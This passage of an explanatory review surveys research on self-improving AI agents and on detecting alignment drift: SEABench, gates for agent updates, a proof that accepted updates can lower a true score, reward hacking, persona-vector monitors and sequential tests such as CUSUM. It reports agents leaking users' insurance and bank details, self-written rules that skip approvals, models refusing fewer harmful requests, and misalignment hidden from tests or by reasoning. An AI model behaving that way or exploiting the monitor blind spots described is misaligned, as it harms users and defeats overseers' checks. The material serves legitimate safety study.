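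One version of this game describes colluding as "investing" in a shared pool, so the agents were not necessarily choosing anything harmful. The game is better evidence of how quickly one success can change a group's behaviour.

Slow erosion and sudden changes require different monitoring. To detect slow erosion, a developer needs a fixed reference and enough measurements to add up small differences. Reversing the latest update would undo little of the drift. For a sudden change, a small test may be enough and a rolling reference can work, but the checks must be frequent. The service agent's developer would have needed to test it more than once every ten rounds to catch the change quickly. After a sudden change, a log might also help the developer identify a single memory to delete.

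### Whether self-improvement caused the failures

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) object in *SEABENCH* that comparisons like those of Shao and colleagues do not show which failures self-improvement caused. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so an agent might fail after an update that did not cause the failure.

Their benchmark, SEABench, simulates a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. It contains 48 sequences of ten tasks. In the first five, the agent receives feedback on its work and may change its standing instructions, its memory or its tools, depending on the sequence. It then loses the ability to change itself and faces five safety tests, each of which it can complete safely. A paired agent that never changed itself takes the same tests.

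A failure counts as a result of self-improvement if the changed agent fails, the unchanged one stays safe, and an AI judge scores the link between the failure and an earlier update at least 4 out of 5. Human labels on 70 answers largely agreed with the judges of safety and task completion, but this comparison did not include the judge that links failures to updates.

In the main result, across Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, the changed agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged agents failed none. The changed agents also completed more tasks (47.2% compared with 35.7%). The failure rate was highest when agents could change their tools (55.8%), compared with 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory.

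But the unchanged agent had zero failures because Das and colleagues kept only tests that it passed. They then rewrote those tests in search of versions that the changed agent would fail. This is a reasonable way to find examples of a danger, but it cannot show how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

The results for all the test versions tried are a better guide than the count of 316 to 0. Changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and unchanged agents failed 833 (24.3%), a difference of about 8 percentage points. These tests still came from a search for failures, and many of them involved the same agents, so the usual significance tests overstate the certainty.

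The paired results also show how hard it is to explain a single failure. In 514 cases only the changed agent failed, and in 242 only the unchanged one did. If chance produced failures equally often in both, roughly 242 of the 514 would have happened anyway, and self-improvement would have caused only about half. The true share would be higher if updates prevented failures in some of the 242 cases, as they may have.

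This criticism affects some of the earlier studies more than others. Comparing the same model before and after training can show that the training changed its behaviour, provided the difference is larger than chance would produce. The fall in refusals from 31.3% to 0.6% is clearly large enough. So are the falls for SE-Agent and AFlow, though each comes from a single process of self-improvement.

For SE-Agent, the longer prompt could still be the cause, rather than the content of its memories. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for prompt length in other agents, which collected experience only from harmless web and household tasks. GPT-4o then carried out 51% of harmful web tasks, up from 37%. When the team replaced its memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%. The other four models in this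 comparison showed the same pattern on web tasks.

Zhao and colleagues also found that retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless. Most memories described how to get something done, and hardly any showed when to stop. Adding experience of refusals helped, but it also made the agents refuse some harmless requests.

Other claims have weaker support. Every agent in the tool experiment wrote or could write a tool before the risky task, so the 65.5% failure rate doesn't show that writing one made any agent less careful. The service agent's collapse at round 60 has a plausible cause, but there was no second run to confirm it. The rule-breaking experiment had no comparison group that went through six rounds without seeing its rewards. The group game is more convincing evidence that outcomes changed behaviour, because success and failure pushed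 it in opposite directions.

### Whether a reviewer would have rejected the updates

Some of the updates in SEABench look easy to reject. One agent permanently instructed itself to include complete insurance numbers in all benefits paperwork. It later put those numbers and bank details into a note telling a friend that the user might be late for dinner. The user had asked for those details, but the unchanged agent handled the same request safely. Another agent wrote, "Approval needed → Assume standard delegation thresholds". A person reading either update would probably have asked for a narrower version.

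The refund memory would be harder to catch because it accurately records that the agent issued a refund and the customer rated it highly. AFlow's three attempts and the tool for removing names would also look sensible to a reviewer who saw only the update.

Shao and colleagues recommend running a set of safety tests on every change an agent makes to itself before the change takes effect, though they did not do this in their own experiments. Das and colleagues link failures to self-improvement as a whole. They note that linking a failure to one update would require comparing the agent with one that lacks only that update.

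Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, come closest to testing a realistic review. In their system, an agent tries out each proposed lesson temporarily before saving it. The lesson must help on similar tasks, cause few failures on tasks that look similar but need a different response, and do little damage to tasks the agent could already solve. If Ĝ is the average gain, P̂ the failure rate and D̂ the average damage, the agent saves the lesson only when

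Ĝ ≥ η, P̂ ≤ δ and D̂ ≤ β,

where η, δ and β are limits set in advance. Even so, 3.6% of the saved lessons were harmful. An agent that saved 100 lessons at that rate would keep three or four harmful ones.

The gate also uses a rolling reference, because it judges each lesson against the current agent. Its test for damage includes only tasks that the current agent can solve, so if one lesson makes the agent lose a skill, the next lesson's test no longer checks for that skill. The experiments covered web, app, customer service and memory tasks, so the 3.6% figure is weak evidence about whether the gate would protect a tendency to refuse harmful requests.

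A gate that tests updates on only a few tasks may mostly react to chance. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), two runs of an unchanged agent on 10 to 14 tasks could differ by about 12 percentage points in either direction. Updates the gate rejected broke previously reliable tasks about as often as rerunning the old version did. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) requires stronger evidence, accepting a new skill only if the lower end of a 95% confidence estimate meets its limits. But it, too, compares the new skill with the current one, and some of its test groups may contain only four tasks.

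In the studies of misevolution, tipping and SEABench, no one reviewed the agents' updates in this way. A researcher could do so by saving every update from a long run and showing each one to a reviewer who doesn't know what happened later. Running the agent with and without each approved update would then show which ones had made it less safe.

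## A proof that updates can all pass and still lower the true score

A gate that tests an update on ten tasks may accept a harmful one by chance, and a gate with a tolerance may accept a long series of slight losses. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues use only counting to prove that even a gate that measures exactly and accepts only strict improvements can accept one update after another while the system gets worse (Proposition 2).

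### Ten tasks and a time limit

Suppose a benchmark has n tasks, numbered from 0 to n − 1, and a program solves a task by outputting 1. The gate allows T steps of computation per task and counts the tasks that the program solves within that limit. This count is the bounded score. The true score is the number of tasks the program would solve with no time limit. In each round, the gate accepts a new program only if its bounded score is higher than the current program's.

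Let n = 2k. For each i from 0 to k, the program p_i treats task x as follows:

- if x < i, it outputs 1 immediately
- if i ≤ x < n − i, it waits for T + 1 steps and then outputs 1
- if x ≥ n − i, it outputs 0, which is wrong

So p_i solves i tasks quickly, solves n − 2i slowly and fails the other i. Only the quick ones count towards the bounded score, which gives

bounded score = i

true score = i + (n − 2i) = n − i.

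Replacing p_i with the next program raises the bounded score by one and lowers the true score by one. With k = 5, there are ten tasks and five updates.

| Program | Solved quickly | Solved slowly | Failed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| p_1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| p_2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| p_3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| p_4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
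| p_5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first update makes task 0 fast and breaks task 9. The gate records the gain on task 0 but misses the loss on task 9, which scores zero both before the update, because time runs out, and after it, because the answer is wrong. Each later update does the same to another pair of tasks.

The gate applies its own measure correctly all five times. It calculates the bounded score exactly, so the score has no noise and is not inflated the way models inflate scores for their own revisions. There is no adversary either, since the programs follow fixed rules and never examine the gate or themselves. The whole loss happens after the time limit, which the bounded score does not cover.

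A chain like this can last at most k updates. Every task solved within the limit also counts towards the true score, so the bounded score can never exceed the true score, and in this example the two are equal after five updates. But a single update can lower the true score by much more than one task. An update that brought one task within the limit and broke the other nine would raise the bounded score from 0 to 1 and cut the true score from 10 to 1.

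The paper's main theorems concern a different failure. They show that no automated gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. The proof constructs a program that runs the gate on its own code, then fails if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it. The result still holds if the gate can make random choices. It does not hold if programs are scored under a time limit, because a program that first had to run the whole gate would run out of time. A gate can then always be right about the time-limited score, and Proposition 2 is about this kind of gate.

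### Why a more sensitive test does not help

A larger test would catch the small rises in compliance that a test with 500 requests misses. But in the chain from p_0 to p_5, each update raises the bounded score by a full task out of ten, so even a gate with zero tolerance accepts it. A larger set of timed tasks would only confirm the rise, and a timed comparison of p_5 with p_0 would show a gain of five tasks.

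Even a rule against breaking anything that works would let every update through, because the tasks that break were never solved in time and the gate therefore has no success to protect. The damage test in Tang and colleagues' gate for saving lessons has the same weakness.

Better statistics can prevent many of the errors that noise causes. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, let agents improve their own prompts, tools and procedures on two reading benchmarks and one coding benchmark. When a simple gate accepted every candidate that scored higher on a validation set, an average of 45.59% of the accepted updates were actually worse. Their gate, TRUST, compares the new and current versions on one task after another and accepts the new one only when the accumulated evidence passes a threshold, which is set by an error budget shared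 across all rounds. With TRUST, that share fell to 2.78%.

"Worse" here means a lower average score over all the tasks the benchmark samples from. If the benchmark stopped every program after T steps, the five updates in the table would all be real improvements by this standard, and TRUST would correctly accept them. More data makes a test more sensitive only to what it already measures.

### Whether real updates make such trades

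Proposition 2 proves that a harmful chain exists, but not how often one would occur. Each step needs an update that worsens something unmeasured to improve something measured, and many updates don't do this. Fixing a bug, for example, may well help with both fast and slow tasks.

Limited resources can make such trades unavoidable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system optimises only the first two. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose each value starts at 5, for a total of 20. If the system maximises the sum of revenue and engagement quality, these rise to about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. The measured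 total grows from 10 to 14.1, while the real total falls from 20 to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, updates that keep passing a fixed measure must eventually lower the true score if the measure leaves something out. Broadly, the conditions are that further gains in each quality add less and less value, and that a neglected quality can fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere. From some starting points the true score rises before it falls, so good early results do not rule out a later decline.

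Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a related conclusion from Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 economic model. An agent that responds to a score and has limited effort will put too little effort into qualities the score omits. Those qualities need not decline, however, because a model that becomes more capable overall can improve on them too, only less than it should.

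A measure that ruled out harmful chains would have to be "unhackable", meaning that raising it never lowers the true score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022), the source of the term, shows that if a system can behave in any way, including at random, a measure is unhackable only when it or the true score is constant. Useful unhackable measures can exist when the system chooses from a finite set of behaviours.

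Experiments have found roughly this kind of tradeoff. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied training that rewards a model for answers that a program can verify. In one run, the share of training problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, so a gate that allowed one attempt per problem would have recorded steady progress. But the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell as training went on.

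With 256 attempts, a model can also get a right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest school mathematics problems. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it had answered, and the trained model for 23 of 25. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same trade-off in a newer model, Qwen3-14B, whose success at the first attempt rose by 2.1 points while its success within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

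Neither number is the true score. The trained model is better for someone who asks a question once, and worse only for someone who can try many times and check the answers. Training can also avoid this trade-off. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning beat its starting model on coding problems by about 10% at every number of attempts from one to 1,024. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), success over many attempts dropped sharply during the first 160 training steps, but then both measures rose slowly.

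The best evidence about dispositions comes from Shao and colleagues' coding systems, which got better at coding but refused fewer malicious requests. Those results compare each system only before and after self-improvement, so they do not show whether refusals fell through a series of small trade-offs or all at once.

### Testing again with more time

Moser and colleagues propose a simple remedy for the time limit. A developer keeps the short limit for ordinary rounds, to keep them fast, and occasionally retests with a longer one. In their chain, a limit of 2T + 1 steps is enough, because the wait takes T + 1 steps and the answer at most T more. The slow successes then count, and the scores fall from 10 to 9 to 8 as the updates accumulate.

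The developer also needs a long-test result for an earlier version. Program p_5 solves five tasks with or without the limit, so anyone who tested only p_5 would conclude that the short benchmark was perfectly accurate.

If a long test takes ten times as much compute as a short one, running it after every 20th update, in addition to the short tests, increases the compute used for testing by 50%. Replacing the short test with the long one after every update would use ten times as much compute as the short tests alone.

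Time limits can also change which real model scores higher. de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, gave four models limits of 64 to 4,096 tokens and, like the gate in the proof, counted an unfinished answer as wrong. On 1,319 school mathematics problems with a limit of 256 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B solved 62.4% and GPT-OSS 20B solved 48.6%. With 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS solved 94.9% and Llama no more than 91.7%. A gate with the shorter limit would have approved replacing GPT-OSS with Llama, even though GPT-OSS does better when it has time to finish. These are separate models, not successive versions of one, but the replacement would have the same form as a step in the proof.

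*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting results over a range of budgets and comparing model generations at the same budgets. A single longer limit may still be too short, because for any limit a developer chooses, a version of the same chain has a longer wait, and the developer does not know in advance how long the wait is.

Giving the model more time also reveals only what the same tasks can measure. It would not have exposed the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, because none of the pre-deployment evaluations tracked it. A refusal test made up of single requests is weak evidence of how a model behaves late in a long conversation, however long the model has to answer. The developer would need to add long conversations to the test. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), in which coding agents keep extending their own programs, also measures how verbose and eroded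 the code becomes, because pass rates miss defects that the tests never exercise.

### A proposer that adapts to the schedule

Moser and colleagues leave open how fast drift can grow if the system that proposes updates adapts to the schedule of longer tests. Their ten tasks can illustrate the problem if the long test follows every fifth update. The first four updates lead to p_4, which solves six tasks. The fifth proposal is a program that solves five tasks quickly and the other five slowly. The gate accepts it because its bounded score of 5 beats p_4's score of 4, and it then solves all ten tasks in the long test. Users had a worse program for four rounds, but the developer's records show no loss.

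Testing at random times would make this harder. If each update had a 20% chance of triggering the long test, the developer would run as many long tests on average, and the chance of catching at least one of the four worse programs would be

1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%.

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) study a similar choice for regulators in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*. They model a firm that benefits from a reputation for quality and a regulator that pays for each inspection. If the regulator mainly wants information, regular reviews are best. If it mainly wants to keep the firm working hard, inspections should be random and equally likely at any moment, however recent the last one was. This result favours random tests for a proposer that adapts, although reputation may not motivate an AI system as it does a firm. The model also gives no estimate of how much quality a system could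 lose between inspections.

Frequent tests alone do not limit that loss, since one update can take the true score from 10 to 1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a machine that optimises a measure which a person regularly revises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee improvement only if the machine changes a limited amount between revisions and sacrifices an unmeasured quality only when it uses the freed resources to improve a measured one. The person must also keep choosing to measure the qualities that matter most at the time. If the machine can waste resources freely, it can do unlimited damage in any interval, however short, and the best available guarantee is to switch it off at the start.

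## How small a shift in a model's behaviour can be measured

A test that measures the right quality can still be too noisy to detect a small change in it. Studies of misaligned models often report rates below 1%, and Kaplan calculates that detecting the hypothetical rise from 0.4% to 0.9% would take about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Repeating the same few questions does not produce independent answers. One widely used test of misalignment has only eight questions, so we can learn little from even thousands of answers about how the model would respond to a ninth.

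Kaplan built a test with a stated precision and tried it on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

### Questions, judge and noise

Each question starts as a stem written to reveal one disposition, such as whether the model would let its operator stop it. Another model then rewords the stem in six ways. Thirty stems concern self-interest, meaning whether the model turns down resources, access or influence that its task does not require. Another thirty concern whether the model accepts human oversight. A third set consists of 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, which are not reworded.

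Answers to six versions of the same question stem tend to agree, so Kaplan counts each stem, rather than each answer, as one independent observation. Treating all the answers as independent would have understated the variance of some comparisons by a factor of three.

An AI judge sorts each answer into a few categories, only one of which counts as aligned. An answer that accepts shutdown only on certain conditions, for example, does not count. The drift between two versions of a model is the difference between their shares of aligned answers. The judge's mistakes don't distort this difference if they are the same for both versions, but the difference won't show a change that lies entirely in the judge's blind spots.

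In the null test, Kaplan had each of the 40 model versions answer all the questions twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers had to be due to chance. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan also had the judge score 600 answers a second time, and 98.5% of the labels stayed the same. In the self-interest comparisons, the judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability, and randomness in the models' answers accounted for most of the rest. Adding more questions would therefore improve the test far more than using a better judge.

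The smallest detectable shift follows from the standard error. Kaplan defines it as the change that the test would detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, which gives

smallest detectable shift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error.

The table shows it in percentage points for some comparisons in which Kaplan found little or no drift.

| Model | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
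|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, first comparison | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |
| Llama, second comparison | 8.3 | 7.6 | 20.5 |

The test is most precise for Qwen with reasoning on. Its answers vary little by chance because it gives the aligned answer on self-interest about 95% of the time, compared with about 63% for Llama.

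Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many stems. Even the most precise of these comparisons would need about 3,400 stems instead of 30 to detect a single step of 0.3 points, like those in the example of the developer with 500 requests. Eleven such steps in the same direction would add up to 3.3 points, which 30 stems would be enough to detect, but only if the latest version is compared with the starting version.

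Differences between servers complicate that comparison. Kaplan found that the unmodified Qwen's results varied by up to about 3 points from one server to another, as much as the smallest shift the test can detect. Most of the largest difference disappeared when Kaplan excluded answers that took no position. Still, a developer who wants a fixed reference should keep the original model and rerun it alongside each new version, because an old score may reflect the server used at the time.

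When the test finds no statistically significant change, Kaplan reports how large a change it could have missed. This bound is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% confidence interval. Two versions of Qwen showed no significant drift. For the first, the measured drift was −1.2 points, with an interval from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound is 2.9 points. For the second, it was −4.7 points with a bound of 9.2, so the result is compatible with a fall of nine points.

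### Drift in known doses

To find out whether the test responds to real drift, Kaplan induced drift by training each model on answers to 6,000 medical questions. A share of the answers, which Kaplan calls the dose, was subtly harmful. Changing the dose changed only how many answers were harmful, not the questions or the amount of training.

Kaplan measured drift against a model trained only on correct advice, to separate the effect of harmful advice from that of training in general. This comparison leaves out any drift caused by the correct-advice training itself. With reasoning off, that training lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 points and Llama's by 19. Kaplan recommends also testing the unmodified model, and anyone tracking total drift needs that result.

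An overall score can also hide drift, as it did in Kaplan's preliminary run with seven dimensions. After wholly harmful training, Qwen's answers were about 18 points less aligned on self-interest and about 16 points less aligned on oversight, but the combined score fell by only 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. If the other five dimensions had stayed the same, an equally weighted average would have fallen by less than 5 points, which this test could not have distinguished from zero.

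Kaplan had chosen those two dimensions because they had moved most, and effects chosen that way usually shrink when measured again. With new questions, the self-interest shift was 12 points and the oversight shift was less than 3, too small to be reliable. The main evidence against using a single score is therefore the self-interest shift. It is still strong evidence, because a 12-point shift in one of seven dimensions moves the average by less than 2 points.

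### Drift that reasoning hides

Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and a setting switches this off. Llama has no separate reasoning phase. The table shows how many points less aligned each model's self-interest answers were than those of a copy of the model trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
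| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed to resist harmful training until nearly all the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights showed a shift that grew steadily with the share of harmful answers. Qwen's medical advice followed the same pattern. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, it gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off. The bound of 2.9 points therefore applies to Qwen only with reasoning on.

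A little reasoning hid most of the shift. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, Kaplan cut the model's reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens. The measured drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with 256 tokens, which were usually too few for the model to finish reasoning.

Kaplan found that in fewer than 2% of replies the model reasoned its way to a selfish choice and then gave a respectable answer. When the two disagreed after wholly harmful training, the reasoning was usually better than the answer.

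Kaplan offers three explanations, which may all be partly right. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how Qwen answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the original safety training. Finally, reasoning makes every version more aligned, which leaves less room at the top of the scale for differences to show, but this alone could not hide 30 points. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, the drift fell from 23 points to 15. That fits the first explanation, but the result is uncertain. Training on the same answers with reasoning included would be a more direct test.

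The way Kaplan handled long replies probably hid some drift too. If Qwen used up its 8,000 tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a drift of about 4 points remained at the 75% dose.

Switching reasoning off may not remove it completely. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that models with both a reasoning mode and a direct-answer mode separate the two only partly, so their direct answers still resemble a milder form of reasoning. That would make the two modes look more alike, so it cannot explain why they differed so much here.

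Each dose was a separate training run from the same original model, so the experiment calibrates a detector but does not show drift accumulating. A model that reached 75% through many small updates might behave differently from one trained on that mixture in a single run. If it instead behaved like the separately trained models at each dose, tests with reasoning on would detect nothing up to that point, whether they used a rolling or a fixed reference, and the drift would then seem to appear suddenly.

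The results also come from two models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, answering questions in a chat. Most doses had only one training run. Two AI judges rated the questions as obviously test-like, about 6 on a 7-point scale, but among the self-interest stems, answers to the most test-like ones drifted no more or less than answers to the others. Kaplan did not study models that hide drift on purpose.

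### Measuring the change inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how researchers in 2025 learned to detect personality traits in these activations. They prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and compared the activations. The difference gives a direction called a persona vector, and movement along it predicts how further training will shift the model's personality.

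Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, combined seven such directions into an alarm. Emergent misalignment means that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Their seven traits include honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and corrigibility, which is willingness to accept correction. If d is the direction for one trait, with length 1, and h_k is the model's average activation on 115 neutral prompts at checkpoint k, the drift in that trait is

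Δs_k = (h_k − h_0) · d.

Both d and h_0 come from the model before training, so the comparison is with a fixed reference. For each model, the team used four training datasets to learn how the seven drifts relate to the share of misaligned answers. The alarm goes off when the predicted share exceeds 6%.

In a test on 468 checkpoints from four models trained on three other datasets, the alarm missed 4 of the 217 checkpoints above the limit (1.8%) and gave false alarms on 2.0% of the rest. A single persona vector for evil missed 3.7% of those above the limit and gave false alarms on 25.5% of the rest.

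The alarm was accurate but rarely gave early warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it went off before the model's answers crossed the limit in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Its main advantage is that it uses fewer resources, because a developer can check activations often and run the full set of questions only after an alarm.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a case in which an internal signal appeared before the model's answers became misaligned. In GPT-4o, a feature associated with toxic characters became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad. At that level, the misalignment score on a test of the model's answers was still 0%. Misalignment appeared in the answers only when the bad share was between 25% and 75%.

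The two results are compatible because Nghiem and colleagues examined when a signal appears during training, while the GPT-4o study examined how much bad data it takes for one to appear. A score of 0% may also just mean that the test was too small or covered the wrong situations.

Kaplan ran Nghiem and colleagues' code on the medical models, with reasoning off. At doses of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, Qwen's power-seeking measurement had moved 20%, 49%, 71% and 94% of the way to its value at 100%. The 20% shift is barely more than chance, since two training runs on the same data differed by 16%. At the 75% dose, the self-interest answers with reasoning off had also moved 71% of the way. An outsider who can switch reasoning off could therefore learn from the answers much of what the activations show.

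Activations can also move a long way without harm. Training Qwen on correct medical advice moved its power-seeking measurement about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, yet its self-interest answers did not become less aligned. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) suggests that persona vectors may overlap with refusal, so a vector named after one trait may respond to another.

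Measuring several traits together helps distinguish harmful training from harmless training. Nghiem and colleagues trained each of four models separately on dangerous and on sensible advice about extreme sports. In two of the models, sensible advice moved the activations 65% and 72% as far as dangerous advice did. The pattern across all seven traits still separated the two kinds of training, missing 6.2% of the checkpoints trained on dangerous advice, with 0.9% false alarms.

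Measuring drift over a long chain of updates is harder, because both the directions and the alarm threshold have to remain valid. The directions may be durable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions from early in pretraining could still steer the finished model. Thresholds seem more fragile. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that harmless updates changed how often detectors with a fixed threshold raised false alarms, although the detectors still ranked cases almost as well as before.

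Nghiem and colleagues' alarm failed when training started from an already misaligned model, and recalibrating the alarm did not make it reliable again. This matters for slow drift because every training round after the first starts from a model that may already have drifted.

A much simpler measurement can detect that a model has changed, but not what changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly sent a model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the next token. Comparing the averages from two dates could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year. This is useful to customers whose provider may change a model without telling them. In a loop that updates its model every round, it would only confirm that each update had taken place.

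Evidence from a model's internals may also be harder to act on. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that people are unlikely to take strong and expensive action unless they can see the model do something wrong. If so, an internal alarm would be most useful as a reason to look for such behaviour.

### What correction leaves behind

A developer who finds drift will try to correct it and then test again. If the correction removes only what the test measures, the rest can keep growing while every later test shows no drift.

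Repeated correction might also favour hidden drift. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a plan in which a developer audits a model during training. If the audit finds a warning sign, the developer goes back, changes the training and tries again. Each repetition selects for models that pass the audits, including any that pass because the audits miss their faults. If a model passes only after many attempts, the developer should worry that it is still misaligned.

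How serious this is depends on how many times the loop is repeated, how good and varied the tests are, and how likely misalignment was to begin with. According to the essay, a developer with many excellent tests could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times, but with only two or three tests and some bad luck, a handful of repetitions could be too many. These are judgements, since no one has measured the effect at that scale.

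A post on the Alignment Forum, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, disputes that repetition is always harmful. In its example, 10% of training attempts produce an aligned model. The test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds of alignment after passing = (10/90) × (90/10) = 1,

which is a probability of 50%. If the developer discards every model that fails and starts again with a new, independent idea, this figure stays the same however many attempts it takes. If the developer instead trains the model to pass the test, the post expects the probability to fall back to about 10%, because the model can learn to pass without becoming aligned.

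A commenter objected that real attempts are not independent, because they come from the same people using the same methods. Suppose we change the example so that there is a 50% chance that the developer's methods produce an aligned model 20% of the time, and a 50% chance that they never do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes at the first attempt is still 50% likely to be aligned. But nine failures in a row make it more likely that the methods do not work, so a model that passes at the tenth attempt is only about 21% likely to be aligned.

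Another reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that training on a test is worthwhile if it improves the model more than it weakens the test. If the training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% but made the test worthless, the developer would end up with a 60% chance of an aligned model instead of 50%.

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on insecure code, then tried to correct it by training it on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from the standard test. When the questions resembled the insecure-code training data, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times as high, though still only 0.41%.

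Mixing good examples into the bad data hid much more of the misalignment. When 20% of its training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% of questions formatted like the code. Kaplan cites a similar 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which safety training on chats made a model look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

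*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training models to avoid activations that a detector associated with harmfulness or dishonesty. With a fixed detector, behaviour hardly improved. When the researchers refitted the detector after each update, the models became less harmful and more honest, and a newly trained detector could still recognise both properties. Training against a detector therefore need not make these properties undetectable, if the detector is refitted as the model changes. The researchers measured this within single training runs, not over a long series of releases.

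Even without any selection for hidden drift, a good test has many chances to miss a harmful update over a long series. Suppose 10% of proposed updates do lasting harm, and a test catches 90% of these and passes every good update. About 1.1% of the accepted updates are then harmful. The chance of having accepted at least one harmful update is 20% after 20 accepted updates and 67% after 100.

A second test that independently caught 90% of what the first one missed would reduce the 67% to about 10%. But two tests may not be independent. To check the first judge, Kaplan had another AI model grade the stored answers from 1 to 7. At the 75% dose with reasoning on, the second judge found no drift either, because both judges graded the same answers.

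## Catching slow change with CUSUM and other sequential tests

A test too small to detect one step may still detect a run of them. For the developer with 500 requests, a single rise of 0.3 percentage points doesn't stand out from the noise, but the results would rarely stay above their starting level for many rounds by chance. Sequential change detection uses this by accumulating evidence over a stream of measurements and signaling as soon as that evidence shows a change.

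### How CUSUM adds up evidence

The statistician E. S. Page published the best-known method, CUSUM, in 1954 for use in industrial quality control. Let z_t be the measurement in round t, expressed as its distance from a target in standard errors. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains why a plain running total of these values is a poor alarm: even if nothing changes, it wanders further and further from zero. Page's sum is

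S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k), starting from S_0 = 0,

with an alarm when S_t exceeds h.

The allowance k is subtracted in every round, so the sum tends to fall unless the measurements have risen by more than k on average. The reset at zero keeps a long quiet period from producing a large negative sum, which a later change would have to offset before it could raise an alarm. The limit h sets how much evidence an alarm requires. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, five readings of 1.6 in a row take the sum from zero to 5.5 and raise the alarm, although each reading is far below the three-standard-error limit of a traditional control chart.

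The allowance comes from a comparison of two hypotheses. Suppose z follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 before the change and δ after it. If f_0 and f_1 are the two probability densities, the evidence from one measurement is the logarithm of their ratio:

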